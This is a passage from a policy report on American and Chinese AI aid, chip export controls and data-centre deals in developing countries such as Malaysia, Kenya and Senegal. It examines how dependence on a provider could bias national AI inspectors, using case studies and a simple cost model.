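The U.S. Department of State's *Artificial Intelligence for American Competitiveness and Economic Security (AI-ACES) in South Asia* offers one award of between $2 million and $5 million for up to 36 months. Applicants must work in at least three of seven countries: Bangladesh, Bhutan, India, the Maldives, Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Eligibility is wider than for FAIIA. American companies, non-profits and universities may apply, and so may foreign non-profits, international organisations and foreign public bodies, so a Nepali ministry could in principle lead the project.

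The tasks are to choose, buy and install American AI technology in critical infrastructure, train people to run it, and help governments with AI strategies and data rules. Some of the training would be useful to an inspector, since the department wants ministries to learn "practical skills for evaluating AI systems" and to understand new risks. The department also wants both national control of data and cross-border data agreements that support American cloud providers, which a government could combine only with careful drafting.

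By the end, at least three South Asian countries should have adopted data and cybersecurity standards that address the risks of "Chinese-linked technology and financing mechanisms". At least 100 small and medium-sized firms should be certified to install American AI in government institutions and critical infrastructure. At least three American partners in the Indo-Pacific should have bought American equipment, "precluding reliance on Chinese-linked alternatives".

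The first of these targets, standards that treat Chinese origin as a risk, could outlast the project and still be in force when an AI inspectorate begins work. The law would then require inspectors to ask more of a Chinese operator than of an American one. There may be good security reasons for such a law, but verification based on it would not be impartial, because the same 48 missing chips would lead to different findings for the two operators.

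The department can end the award whenever it chooses, including when it decides that the project no longer advances the American national interest. A recipient office might therefore worry about displeasing the American government, but it would lose only a share of $5 million. A foreign government that took the money would also have to accept terms unrelated to AI, on abortion, gender and what the administration calls "discriminatory equity ideology".

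### Pax Silica and the pilot in Panama

The largest of the three grants, the U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project*, comes from the fund of Pax Silica, the supply-chain coalition. It offers about $50 million in one to three awards, normally for 24 months, to American companies, non-profits and universities. Work starts in Panama and then moves to other countries.

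The money is for a system to track goods in the AI supply chain. Panama's customs service would receive software that processes importers' filings and cargo manifests, scores each shipment for risk and flags anomalies. A second component would use AI models to compare x-ray images and photographs with the declared contents, to detect wrong goods, wrong quantities and odd densities. Shippers that pass could join a register of trusted parties and use a "Fast Lane" through customs. The third component is a log of each item's journey, with cryptographic signatures so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.

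This is the part of either country's offer that comes closest to the work of an AI inspectorate. Customs officers who could track servers from the factory to the port would have much of the information needed for the chip register in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, and they could check an operator's declaration against evidence that did not come from the operator.

The Fast Lane could make inspections less impartial. State describes the project as an alternative to "supply chains tied to strategic competitors" and to a rival logistics platform, presumably China's Logink, so trusted status is likely to go mostly to American and allied shippers. The notice does not expressly bar Chinese shippers, and the system could be quite fair if the software scored them by the same rules. If the rules differed, Chinese servers would wait for inspection while American servers passed through. Customs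 officers would then find more discrepancies in Chinese cargo because they inspected it more often, and anyone who later compared the records would conclude that Chinese importers cheated more.

The State Department will also stay closely involved in running the system. It must approve every foreign participant and sub-contractor, and it keeps rights to use the intangible property that the project creates, which would normally include the software. The contractor must track in real time how many shipments are screened, cleared and flagged. Panama will learn to use the tool independently. The department expects money from outside the US government to sustain the tool after the pilot, and much would then depend on who maintained the risk scores.

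Few of the poorest states can take part. The notice names 21 priority countries and economies, among them Costa Rica, India, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, the Philippines and Vietnam, but none in Africa. Asked whether a project in Nigeria could qualify, officials answered in the U.S. Department of State's *Questions and Answers* (2026) that activities were limited to the listed countries. Applicants may suggest countries for the second phase, and the department will choose. By contrast, ten African states were among the first signatories of WAICO. Vietnam is both a priority country and a first signatory of WAICO, which suggests that at least one government sees no need yet to choose between the United States and China.

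None of the three notices places a duty on a host government. The department can stop paying a contractor, but the host can send its officials to every course and then buy from Huawei. The notices set out which results the department would count as success, and the host's officials can read them on a public website.

### Chips that come with American checks

The firmest American conditions apply to advanced chips, because Washington can block their export. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, set the current conditions in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect when it was published on 19 November. The bureau is taking comments for 60 days, so details may change. The rule also formally withdrew the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement that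 had never been enforced.

Exporters already needed licences to send advanced chips to certain countries. The bureau has added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to these countries, where it sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States do not need a licence for these five countries if they meet reporting requirements.

Suppose the Brazilian government wants a national AI data centre. If a Brazilian company will own the chips, the exporter must apply for a licence and wait. If an American cloud company builds the centre, the chips need no licence as long as the company files its reports. The rule gives Brazil a reason to let an American company run the centre, and a Brazilian inspectorate would then have more American operators to inspect.

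A second requirement applies to data centres everywhere. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China and several very poor states. If the chips are already in place when such a customer arrives, the data centre's owner or operator may have to get the licence. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain one or face restrictions on future exports. Officials will consider applications case by case, and the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run are exempt.

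To comply, data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. American officials can also inspect the data centres. The bureau has long made end-use checks, in which officials, some posted at American embassies, visit a buyer before or after delivery to confirm that the goods are where they should be. A host government can refuse a visit, but under a 2022 policy this can put the buyer on a list of unverified companies and eventually on the Entity List, which largely cuts a company off from American technology.

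The Bureau of Industry and Security has also warned host governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It mentions import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under American export controls as possible consequences. A small state could not ignore these threats as it might ignore the loss of a grant.

American hardware can therefore come with checks that the American government oversees. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a large agreement of this kind. Commerce will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, including up to 200,000 for data centres operated by American companies. The agreement sets requirements for physical access, remote access and knowledge of customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will continuously monitor compliance.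 Qatar is far richer than most recipient states and presumably bargained harder than they could. The department writes that earlier agreements in the region contained similar requirements.

These checks would help an AI inspectorate to count chips. In the example of the two data centres, the 48 chips missing from the American-supplied site might have gone to China, so the American government would want to know about them at least as much as the host did. An authority that depended on American goodwill would therefore have good reason to investigate. Dependence could make it stricter with American-supplied hardware here, rather than more lenient.

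The bureau wants to know where the chips are and whether a Chinese company is using them. An AI agreement would also require someone to check the size of training runs, whoever started them. A host that missed a Chinese tenant could lose its access to chips, but under present American rules it would lose nothing if it missed an oversized training run by an American company. A ministry with few inspectors would therefore have good reason to send them to look for Chinese tenants.

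Washington and the host state would also have unequal access to information. The operator of an American-supplied site may have given Washington its customer records before the national authority asked for them, and the bureau would decide whether to share what it learned on its own visits. A Chinese company renting computing power there could not rely on the host's promise of confidentiality, because the host would not control all copies of its records. The Chinese programme texts contain no comparable checks.

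### The American case

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made the American case to developing states at the summit in India. According to the White House, he said they were falling behind richer countries in adopting AI and urged them to use it in health care, education, farming, energy and public services. He said real sovereignty "means owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He advised against aiming for complete self-sufficiency and said buyers of American technology could keep sensitive data within their borders.

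Much of this argument is sound. Hardly any developing state could make its own advanced chips, so the practical choice is between suppliers, and delay harms patients and pupils. Barring a rival's firms from maintaining a power grid is an ordinary precaution. But a government that owns its servers and still needs the Commerce Department's permission to take on a large Chinese customer is sovereign only in Kratsios's sense. Storing data at home also does not settle who can read it, since American cloud companies must obey valid American legal orders for data they control, wherever it is.

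In its spring notice for FAIIA, the U.S. Department of State complained of a Chinese "false narrative" that the United States restricts access to AI. After the November rule, a Brazilian or Indonesian official might find the Chinese claim more persuasive, even though the bureau's stated purpose is to stop diversion.

Kratsios also called on governments to reject global governance of AI, which he associated with bureaucracy and central control. He had made the same objection at the UN Security Council in September 2025. This position differs greatly from the American resolution of 2024, and it directly affects verification. A country that bases its AI strategy on the American approach is, for now, following a government that opposes most features of an international inspectorate. The country's new strategy may not provide for a national authority at all. American advice would presumably change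 if the United States signed an agreement with inspections, which its talks with Beijing leave possible but unlikely.

### Help or export promotion

The administration itself describes much of the American offer as export promotion. When Commerce opened the call for packages, Under Secretary William Kimmitt spoke of supporting American jobs and of global AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values", according to the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). Critics of WAICO suspect that China likewise wants global AI infrastructure built on Chinese standards.

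Training is optional in the packages, and FAIIA's contractor must report the dollar value of deals. Only part of the offer counts as capacity-building. A civil servant who learns to evaluate any AI system gains a general skill. A certificate in installing American products also gives a technician a skill, but it is worth less if the next data centre is Chinese.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the programme is not strategic enough, and that the administration should treat it as economic statecraft and stop using it to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. They wrote five months before Commerce chose the first packages, but the selection rules partly supported their criticism, since they set no limit on the number of packages and Commerce intended to select every proposal it found to be in the national interest. If they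 are right, many recipients will be customers of American companies, much as they would have been without the programme. Customers can switch suppliers, which may protect an inspector better than gratitude would, but that protection weakens once a country has built its public services on one supplier's equipment.

The table compares the two offers as they stand in the programme documents, before any contract for a particular project.

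| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 33 full-stack packages for sale; advanced chips, often under licence; a cargo-tracking system, first in Panama | Help with AI and digital networks; regional centres for applying AI; a WAICO platform to match suppliers and buyers |
| Training | Courses for officials and local experts; certificates for at least 100 firms in South Asia; volunteers; optional in the packages | Ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025; 5,000 places over five years |
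| Help with governance | Drafting of AI strategies, laws and the mandates of governing bodies, in line with US approaches | Exchanges on testing, certification and regulation; alignment of rules and standards through WAICO |
| Money committed | Up to about $59 million in the three grants; no sum in the White House announcement for the World Bank fund or the volunteers | No sum in Wang's account of the 2024 plan; WAICO dues not yet set |
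| Written conditions | No Chinese companies in the packages; for chips, licences in many countries, checks on customers and US monitoring; no duties on host governments in the grant notices | Dues and a year's notice to leave WAICO; none stated for the workshops |

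## What has been delivered, and who controls the records

American and Chinese companies have already put a good deal of computing infrastructure into developing countries, but the exact amount is hard to find out. Who can log in to a finished data centre depends on the equipment, the contracts and the staff, and the programme documents do not show who has this access. This matters to an inspector because whoever keeps a site's records can alter or withhold them.

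### Counting what exists

In 2021 Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, counted 70 deals in 41 countries in which governments or state companies bought cloud infrastructure or e-government services from Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. Because they counted deals, a contract for a building that never opened would count as much as a working site. The deals also predate most of the current demand for AI chips.

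Official totals can also rise without any new projects. DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China’s Digital Silk Road* notes that Chinese companies and local officials sometimes rebrand existing commercial projects as part of the Digital Silk Road, the digital branch of the Belt and Road Initiative. American totals could have the same flaw if the export programme approves deals that companies would have made anyway, but its first packages are only weeks old, so there is little to count yet.

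In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute looked for data centres that specialise in AI and found them in only 32 countries. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of those that other organisations can use. The researchers relied heavily on what cloud companies publish about the chips they rent out in each region. Customers would soon notice a false list, but a company has no reason to advertise a site it keeps for itself.

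Host governments have their own figures. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that Malaysia had 55 data centres in operation in November 2026, out of 117 approved. *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (CNA, 2026) reports that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in the sector since 2021. Neither figure separates American-supplied sites from Chinese-supplied ones. Africa has far less capacity to classify by supplier. *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (Africa Confidential, 2026) puts the whole continent at 0.6 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity.

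Training figures come almost entirely from the organisations that do the training, and they measure different things. Microsoft announced in late 2024 that it would give AI skills to 800,000 Malaysians by the end of 2025, while China has promised 5,000 training places to the whole developing world over five years. Presumably most of the Malaysians were to take short online courses, whereas some of the Chinese places involve flying officials to China for weeks. Neither total shows how many people would be able to count the chips in a data centre.

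### Malaysia

Malaysia's data centres have both Chinese and American customers. Malaysia, Kenya and Senegal all signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, an article on Supercar Blondie, a site known mainly for covering cars. The article lists ten African and twelve Asian countries, the same totals that The Straits Times gives.

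The site that has caused the government most trouble is in Johor, the southern state next to Singapore. Speedmatrix, a subsidiary of the Singaporean company Megaspeed, operated Nvidia chips there in a data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. It did so for the Chinese company Alibaba, according to a New York Times report that Tan cites. Because the chips were American and the customer reportedly Chinese, an official who wanted to favour one of the two powers would first have to decide which of them to associate the site with.

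The records were probably just as scattered. YTL would have had the electricity bills and entry logs, Speedmatrix would have had the schedule of which machines were busy, and only the customer would have known what model it was training. American export law applies to the chips wherever they go, Singapore can investigate the parent company, and Chinese law binds Alibaba.

The Malaysian government could see little of this by itself. Since July 2025, anyone who exports high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or ships them through the country, has needed a permit from the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry. Importing them requires no permit (The Business Times, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, 2026). The ministry therefore has a record of chips that leave lawfully but no matching record of arrivals, and it has had to go through customs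 data to find out whether Speedmatrix's chips stayed in the country. The New York Times counted more than 200 shipments to the company between June 2024 and June 2025.

Officials had also visited the sites. Megaspeed claimed in December 2025 that inspections by the ministry, the US Bureau of Industry and Security and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers (The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* (2026)). The ministry replied eleven months later that its visits were routine monitoring and did not clear anyone of wrongdoing. It has not published what its staff counted.

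This is the closest any of the three countries has come to verification, but it is not a good test of impartiality. No count was published, so there is no finding to examine, and no record shows how the ministry treated a comparable site with American customers. The exchange suggests that an inspection without a written result can do harm, since the company was able to advertise that the inspection had cleared it of wrongdoing.

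#### A register with a gap in it

Malaysia plans a law to monitor data centres and their chips, Reuters reported in *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Operators would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs), the usual chips for AI, that they import. Parliament may receive the bill in 2027.

However, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told a Malaysian newspaper that the duty would cover only GPUs subject to American export controls (The Straits Times, *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, 2026). If one of the two data centres with 2,048 chips each used Nvidia hardware and the other used Huawei's, the Malaysian authority would receive a declaration only from the first. It could find 48 Nvidia chips missing but would have no declared number of Huawei chips to compare with its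 count. This gap would result from American pressure and would benefit the Chinese supplier.

Malaysia has had some difficulty establishing whether it has Huawei's AI chips. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that a project would use 3,000 of them. Her office withdrew the statement the next day, and Huawei told Bloomberg that it had not sold any in Malaysia.

Customers are even harder to count. Johari said that the ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, thought this understandable because confidentiality agreements bind most operators, and a company that rents out only floor space and power may not know who uses the machines. The American rule will reveal some names, but it applies only to Chinese customers who get the equivalent of about 750 H100s or more, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets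 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That threshold is about 47 times the cluster size at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require a declaration.

Electricity readings would fill only part of the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* warns that power use varies too much for this method, and that the law could fail without physical audits. In the example, the 48 missing chips are 2.3 per cent of the total. A busy chip can draw several times as much power as an idle one, so a quiet weekend would change the reading by far more than the missing chips.

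#### What Washington could ask for

On 13 November 2026 the ministry said that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Eleven days later the government was preparing to advise data centres not to host or serve seven companies that the United States had blacklisted, including Speedmatrix. By 3 December DayOne, a large operator that grew out of a Chinese company's international business, had dropped Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

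The two positions are compatible, because advice is not enforcement. But Speedmatrix lost a host because of an American decision, before the Malaysian authorities had reported any findings. A careful government might have given the same advice about any company under police investigation, and operators had enough reason to fear for their own supply of chips.

The same ministry is bargaining with Washington over tariffs. In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement that set the American tariff on its goods at 19 per cent and exempted 1,711 product categories. One article, which drew heavy criticism at home, would have required Malaysia to match certain restrictions that the United States placed on third countries for security reasons. The US Supreme Court later struck down the legal basis for the tariffs, and in March 2026 Johari called the agreement "null and void". Nation Thailand's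 *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026) adds that the agreement's legal status has since become less clear. Talks will run into the first quarter of 2027, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026), and Malaysia hopes to keep the total tariff at or below 19 per cent.

One ministry thus attracts investors, negotiates with the American government and visits the data centres. Each of these roles could put pressure on a national authority inside the ministry before any inspector arrived.

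Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on 1 December that he accepted American conditions on chips that American companies make in Malaysia. Under those conditions, he said, the chips may go only to the United States. He said he accepted them because Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its electronics industry. But he refused any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing and making chips for their own market (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)).

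### Kenya

In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre north-west of Nairobi. It was due to open by May 2026, but the developers have not built it. Africa Confidential described the project as suspended in August 2026, and a month later *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) called it Microsoft's most stalled project in Africa.

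Explanations for the delay differ. Ruto blames a lack of electricity, saying the data centre would have needed a third of Kenya's installed capacity of about 3,000 megawatts. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reports that, according to officials, the Treasury never approved the funding. Bloomberg's sources said that Microsoft and G42 wanted the government to guarantee annual payment for a fixed amount of capacity, and that it could not offer as much as they asked (summarised in Jaiswal, *Setback for Microsoft's Africa cloud ambitions*, 2026). Money seems the better explanation for the delay to the first phase, because NDTV's *Microsoft's $1 Billion Kenya Data Centre Project Halts Over Payment* puts that phase at only about 100 megawatts. A third of the national supply corresponds to the full gigawatt planned for later.

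John Tanui, the senior official at Kenya's information ministry, says the project has "not failed or withdrawn". Talks also continue with a local developer, EcoCloud, on a separate 60-megawatt site.

If the project had gone ahead on those terms, the Kenyan government would have been a guaranteed customer of a facility that its officials might later inspect. The facility would have run Microsoft's Azure cloud, so Microsoft would presumably have kept the usage logs. Kenyan officials could have read the electricity meter and walked round the building. American law could have compelled Microsoft to hand over records, and Emirati law could have compelled G42 to do the same. The Chinese government would have had no obvious means of access, since G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it.

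China's project, a state data centre and smart-city systems at the new town of Konza, meanwhile exists. Kenya signed the deal with Huawei in 2019 for 17.5 billion shillings, then about $170 million, with a Chinese loan to pay for it. Kenya's state data centre therefore came from Huawei, although the announcements of 2024 made the country look dependent on the United States. The American presence has since shrunk. *Microsoft's Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Microsoft told its engineers in Nairobi on 12 October that it was closing their operations.

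An unbuilt data centre may still give the provider some influence. A government that hopes to revive a billion-dollar investment has reason to accommodate the provider, perhaps more so than a government whose data centre is already running.

### Senegal

Senegal's national data centre at Diamniadio, outside Dakar, opened in June 2021. Reuters reported at the time that it cost about €70 million, that a Chinese loan paid for it, and that Huawei provided equipment and technical support. President Macky Sall told the government to move its data there from servers abroad, citing digital sovereignty.

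Formally, Senegal has more control than Malaysia or Kenya. The state owns the site, and a state company, now called Sénégal Numérique, operates it and keeps the logs, with no foreign cloud company involved. Chinese law can compel Huawei but not Sénégal Numérique. How much control Senegal has in practice depends on whether its engineers can maintain the equipment and read its logs without Huawei's help, and on what remote access the maintenance contract allows.

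Diamniadio matters to verification because it was built to host ministries' systems, though it may never hold enough AI chips to interest an inspector. If Sall's order still stands when Senegal sets up a national authority, the authority will keep its files there. The serial numbers, floor plans and customer names that American operators had declared would then be stored on Huawei equipment. Those operators would worry more about leaks than about a lenient inspection of Diamniadio.

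The table puts the same questions to all three sites. The entries on usage logs are partly inference from who runs the equipment.

| | Johor, Malaysia | Kenya (not built) | Diamniadio, Senegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the site | YTL, a Malaysian company | Microsoft and G42 as investors | The Senegalese state |
| Operator | Speedmatrix, a Singaporean company's subsidiary | Microsoft, for the cloud service | Sénégal Numérique, a state company |
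| Chips and cloud | Nvidia chips that the tenant brought | Microsoft Azure | Huawei equipment |
| Usage logs | Speedmatrix and its customers | Microsoft | Sénégal Numérique, perhaps also Huawei's maintenance staff |
| Foreign law with a hold on the provider | American, Singaporean and, for the reported customer, Chinese | American and Emirati | Chinese |
| What the host could see unaided | Building, electricity, customs records | Building and electricity | Whatever its own engineers can read |

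### Access from outside

The best-known allegation that a provider took data from a building it had supplied concerns the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for, built and handed over in 2012. In January 2018 Le Monde, citing unnamed people inside the organisation, reported that its servers had been busiest between midnight and two in the morning, when the offices were empty, because they were copying their contents to Shanghai. According to the newspaper, this went on for five years before technicians noticed. The African Union then bought its own servers and turned down a Chinese offer to configure them.

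China's ambassador to the African Union called the report absurd. Moussa Faki Mahamat, the head of the African Union's commission, called it false during a visit to Beijing. In 2019 the African Union signed a new cooperation agreement with Huawei. No one has published the network records that could settle the matter. Outsiders cannot tell whether Faki denied the story because it was untrue or because he did not want to quarrel with a donor. If the report was right, the African Union took five years to notice, despite having its own technical staff.

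In August 2019, The Wall Street Journal alleged that Huawei employees working with the security services of Uganda and Zambia had helped them get into the communications of government opponents. The targets were the singer and politician Bobi Wine in Uganda and bloggers in Zambia. Huawei and officials in both countries rejected the report. The Journal did not find that the Chinese government had received any of the material or that Huawei's managers in China had known. If its account is accurate, the technicians served the host government. That would still alarm an American operator who had to file declarations with an office where such technicians worked, because they would have had the skill and access to read the declarations.

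On the American side, the law is public. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider under American jurisdiction that receives a valid order to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the servers are. These orders come from investigations, usually criminal ones, so the Act does not let an official in Washington browse a ministry's files. The Act gives providers a special procedure for objecting that an order would break a foreign country's law, but only if that country has a data agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do but Malaysia, Kenya and Senegal do not. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent, though he said this had never happened.

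American intelligence has also had less formal means. Documents that Edward Snowden took from the National Security Agency describe how its staff intercepted routers on their way to foreign customers, fitted them with surveillance implants and sent them on. Cisco, whose equipment appeared in a photograph of the work, protested to President Obama and said that it did not cooperate. A national authority could therefore choose an honest supplier and still receive equipment that someone else had altered in transit. A Chinese law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, though Huawei maintains that the law does not oblige it to install secret access.

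### Service cut-offs

In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49 per cent. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email and Teams accounts. Nayara complained to the Delhi High Court that it had lost access to its own data, under licences it had paid for. Microsoft said it was discussing continuity of service with the European Union, and it restored the accounts within days. India does not recognise such sanctions, but an American supplier had applied them to a company in India. A recipient that considers only American law therefore misses part of the risk.

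In a disputed case from the same year, the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court. That might not reassure an inspector whose finding displeased Washington, because an individual could lose access even if the institution kept it.

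Whole countries have since lost access to AI models. In June 2026 Washington restricted foreign access to Fable and Mythos 5, then the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic, without warning and on grounds of national security. It later reversed the decision. India had joined Pax Silica, the American coalition, in February, but received no advance notice. Simanjuntak (2026), a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, writes that India asked for assurance that this would not happen again.

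Taking back chips that have been delivered is harder than stopping the supply of new ones. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department asked for its sales records, according to a government statement in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

China's equivalent would probably be its control over technicians and spare parts. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that the manufacturer Foxconn had recalled several hundred Chinese engineers from iPhone factories in India, while Beijing was discouraging the transfer of skills and equipment. Foxconn is Taiwanese and gave no public reason, so this is weak evidence about what the Chinese government would do to a data centre in Dakar. But a recipient that depends on visiting technicians can lose them even if its servers stay on.

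These episodes make it credible that a provider could punish a national authority for an unwelcome finding, or read its files before deciding whether to punish it. But none of them involved an inspection, or an official who changed a finding because of that possibility. Evidence that officials do so would have to come from places where inspectors have worked under such pressure.

### Models that run locally

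Running an open-weight model on a ministry's own machines removes one of these dependencies and keeps the developer from seeing officials' questions. A ministry using a Chinese open-weight model in June 2026 would not have noticed the American restriction. A national authority could use such a model to search declarations for duplicate serial numbers without sending the file to Beijing or California.

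The ministry needs only two servers, each with eight H100s, to run DeepSeek-V3. The model's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in one server. Two servers contain sixteen chips, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would allow to go undeclared.

The ministry still has to get chips from the old suppliers. If it rents them from an American cloud company, that company has the logs whether or not the model is Chinese. If it runs the model on Huawei servers, it needs someone to repair them. DFRLab describes how Chinese companies bundle networks, data centres, applications and rules for governing them, so that buying one makes it easier to buy the next. Free models, including small boxed systems for places with little computing power, make the bundle more attractive.

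An official cannot read the parameters and see how the model will behave. If it were somewhat less likely to question one country's paperwork than another's, the authority might discover this only by testing it on matched files. Local operation also makes it harder to see what others are doing, because anyone with a few servers can modify an open-weight model, and the work is spread over small sites that no cloud company records.

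### States that accept both offers

No Southeast Asian country appears among the signatories of both the WAICO agreement and Pax Silica. Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar signed the WAICO agreement on the first day, and Brunei and Vietnam followed two weeks later. Simanjuntak counts 24 signatories of Pax Silica by June 2026, of which only Singapore and the Philippines are from the region. These memberships seem to fit the division of developing states into American and Chinese camps that commentators sometimes describe.

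The division is much less clear once other agreements are included. Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade agreements with the United States in October 2025, and Indonesia did so in February 2026, all with provisions on the minerals that electronics need. Three of the seven WAICO signatories in the region have thus made formal deals with both powers. If Vietnam is counted because it is a priority country for the cargo-tracking grant, the total is four, leaving only Brunei, Laos and Myanmar. Kazakhstan is in the same position as Vietnam. The total is fairly uncertain because a trade agreement is not AI assistance, a country may be eligible for a grant without accepting it, and Malaysia's agreement may no longer be valid.

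Simanjuntak explains the pattern as hedging, since a separate deal brings much of the same investment as joining Pax Silica without visibly aligning a government with Washington. Public opinion is a poor guide to these choices. In a 2026 survey by ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore, 66.3 per cent of Singaporean respondents said they would pick China if forced to choose, though their government had joined the American coalition. In the Philippines, where 76.8 per cent would pick the United States, signing was in line with public opinion.

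A state with two providers might inspect more fairly than a state with one, because it can turn to the other if one takes offence. It might equally avoid inspecting either. Much would depend on who supplied the office doing the inspecting and who supplied the site. The Malaysian ministry could face American pressure when it looked at Speedmatrix's chips and worry about Chinese investment when it asked who was renting them.

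## Theory and field experiments on inspectors who depend on an interested party

Many inspectors depend on someone with an interest in the result, and economists have measured how some of these inspectors behave. The closest evidence is an experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment mainly concerns money, which is only one of the ways assistance could bias a national authority.

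### How assistance could change a finding

The most obvious way aid can bias an inspector is through fear of losing it. For example, the head of an authority might find 48 chips missing at an American-supplied data centre and remember that his country's next order of chips needs an American licence. If he thinks reporting the missing chips might lose his country the licence, that fear can bias him even if it is mistaken and nobody in Washington has threatened him. A provider can therefore benefit from leverage it never uses, and there would be no record of a threat.

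An authority that relies on the provider's tools and records can reach false findings even if its officials do not fear the provider. If it counts chips with the provider's software, or checks declarations against logs that the provider keeps, its findings can only be as accurate as the software and the logs, so an honest official may unknowingly sign a false one.

Training can also leave inspectors with lasting habits. An instructor from a cloud company might teach, correctly, that operators often return failed chips to the manufacturer. His students will then accept that explanation more readily. The authority is lax but impartial if they accept it from every operator, but operators from the instructor's country will have an easier time if they accept it only when the paperwork looks like what they saw on the course.

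Hope of a reward from the rival power can bias a state against its supplier. A state that depends on American chips may also want a Chinese loan and expect Beijing to appreciate a finding against an American operator. This hope could cancel out the state's fear of Washington, or it could lead to a finding against an innocent firm.

Assistance can also make inspections fairer. A second provider makes the first one easier to replace, so its displeasure matters less. Training also makes inspectors better at finding violations. Suppose an untrained authority notices one violation in five, wherever it occurs, and reports them all. After an American course it notices three in five, but doesn't report half of those it finds at American-supplied sites. It now reports 60 per cent of the violations at Chinese-supplied sites and 30 per cent at American-supplied ones. The authority is no longer impartial,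 yet it reports more of the violations at American-supplied sites than it used to.

### When it pays to suppress a finding

A small model shows how some of these pressures interact. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The authority has found a real violation at a site that its provider's firm owns or supplies, and it must decide whether to report it. Four quantities matter:

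- A is the value of the provider's aid;
- w is the chance that an adverse finding costs the state that aid;
- d is the chance that somebody exposes a suppressed finding;
- P is the cost to the state if that happens.

An authority that cares only about these costs will suppress the finding if

wA > dP.

Let A = 10, w = 0.3, d = 0.1 and P = 20. The authority's expected loss is then 3 if it reports and 2 if it suppresses, so it suppresses. If the chance of exposure rises to 0.2, the expected loss from suppression rises to 4 and the authority reports. With the chance of exposure still at 0.1, it would also report if a rival provider would replace half of the lost aid, because the expected loss from reporting would fall to 1.5. The two expected losses are equal if the chance of exposure is 15 per cent, or if a rival would replace a third of the lost aid.

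Now suppose that the rival would reward an adverse finding with something worth 8, and that the authority thinks it has a 50% chance of receiving it, so the expected reward is 4. If the violation is real, the expected reward exceeds the expected loss of aid, and the authority reports the violation.

At a site with no violation, the reward encourages a false accusation. The authority loses nothing by reporting honestly there. A false accusation brings an expected gain of 4, but also an expected loss of 3 from the risk to the aid and 2 from the risk of exposure. The last figure assumes that an invented violation is as likely to be exposed as a hidden one, and as damaging to the authority. The authority would lose 1 on average by making the accusation, so it clears the site. But if the rival would also replace half of the lost aid, the expected loss of aid falls to 1.5, and the authority gains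 0.5 on average from the accusation.

| Situation | Expected cost of an honest report | Expected cost of a false one | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation, starting numbers | 3 | 2 | Suppresses it |
| Real violation, d = 0.2 | 3 | 4 | Reports it |
| Real violation, rival replaces half the aid | 1.5 | 2 | Reports it |
| Real violation, expected reward of 4 | −1 | 2 | Reports it |
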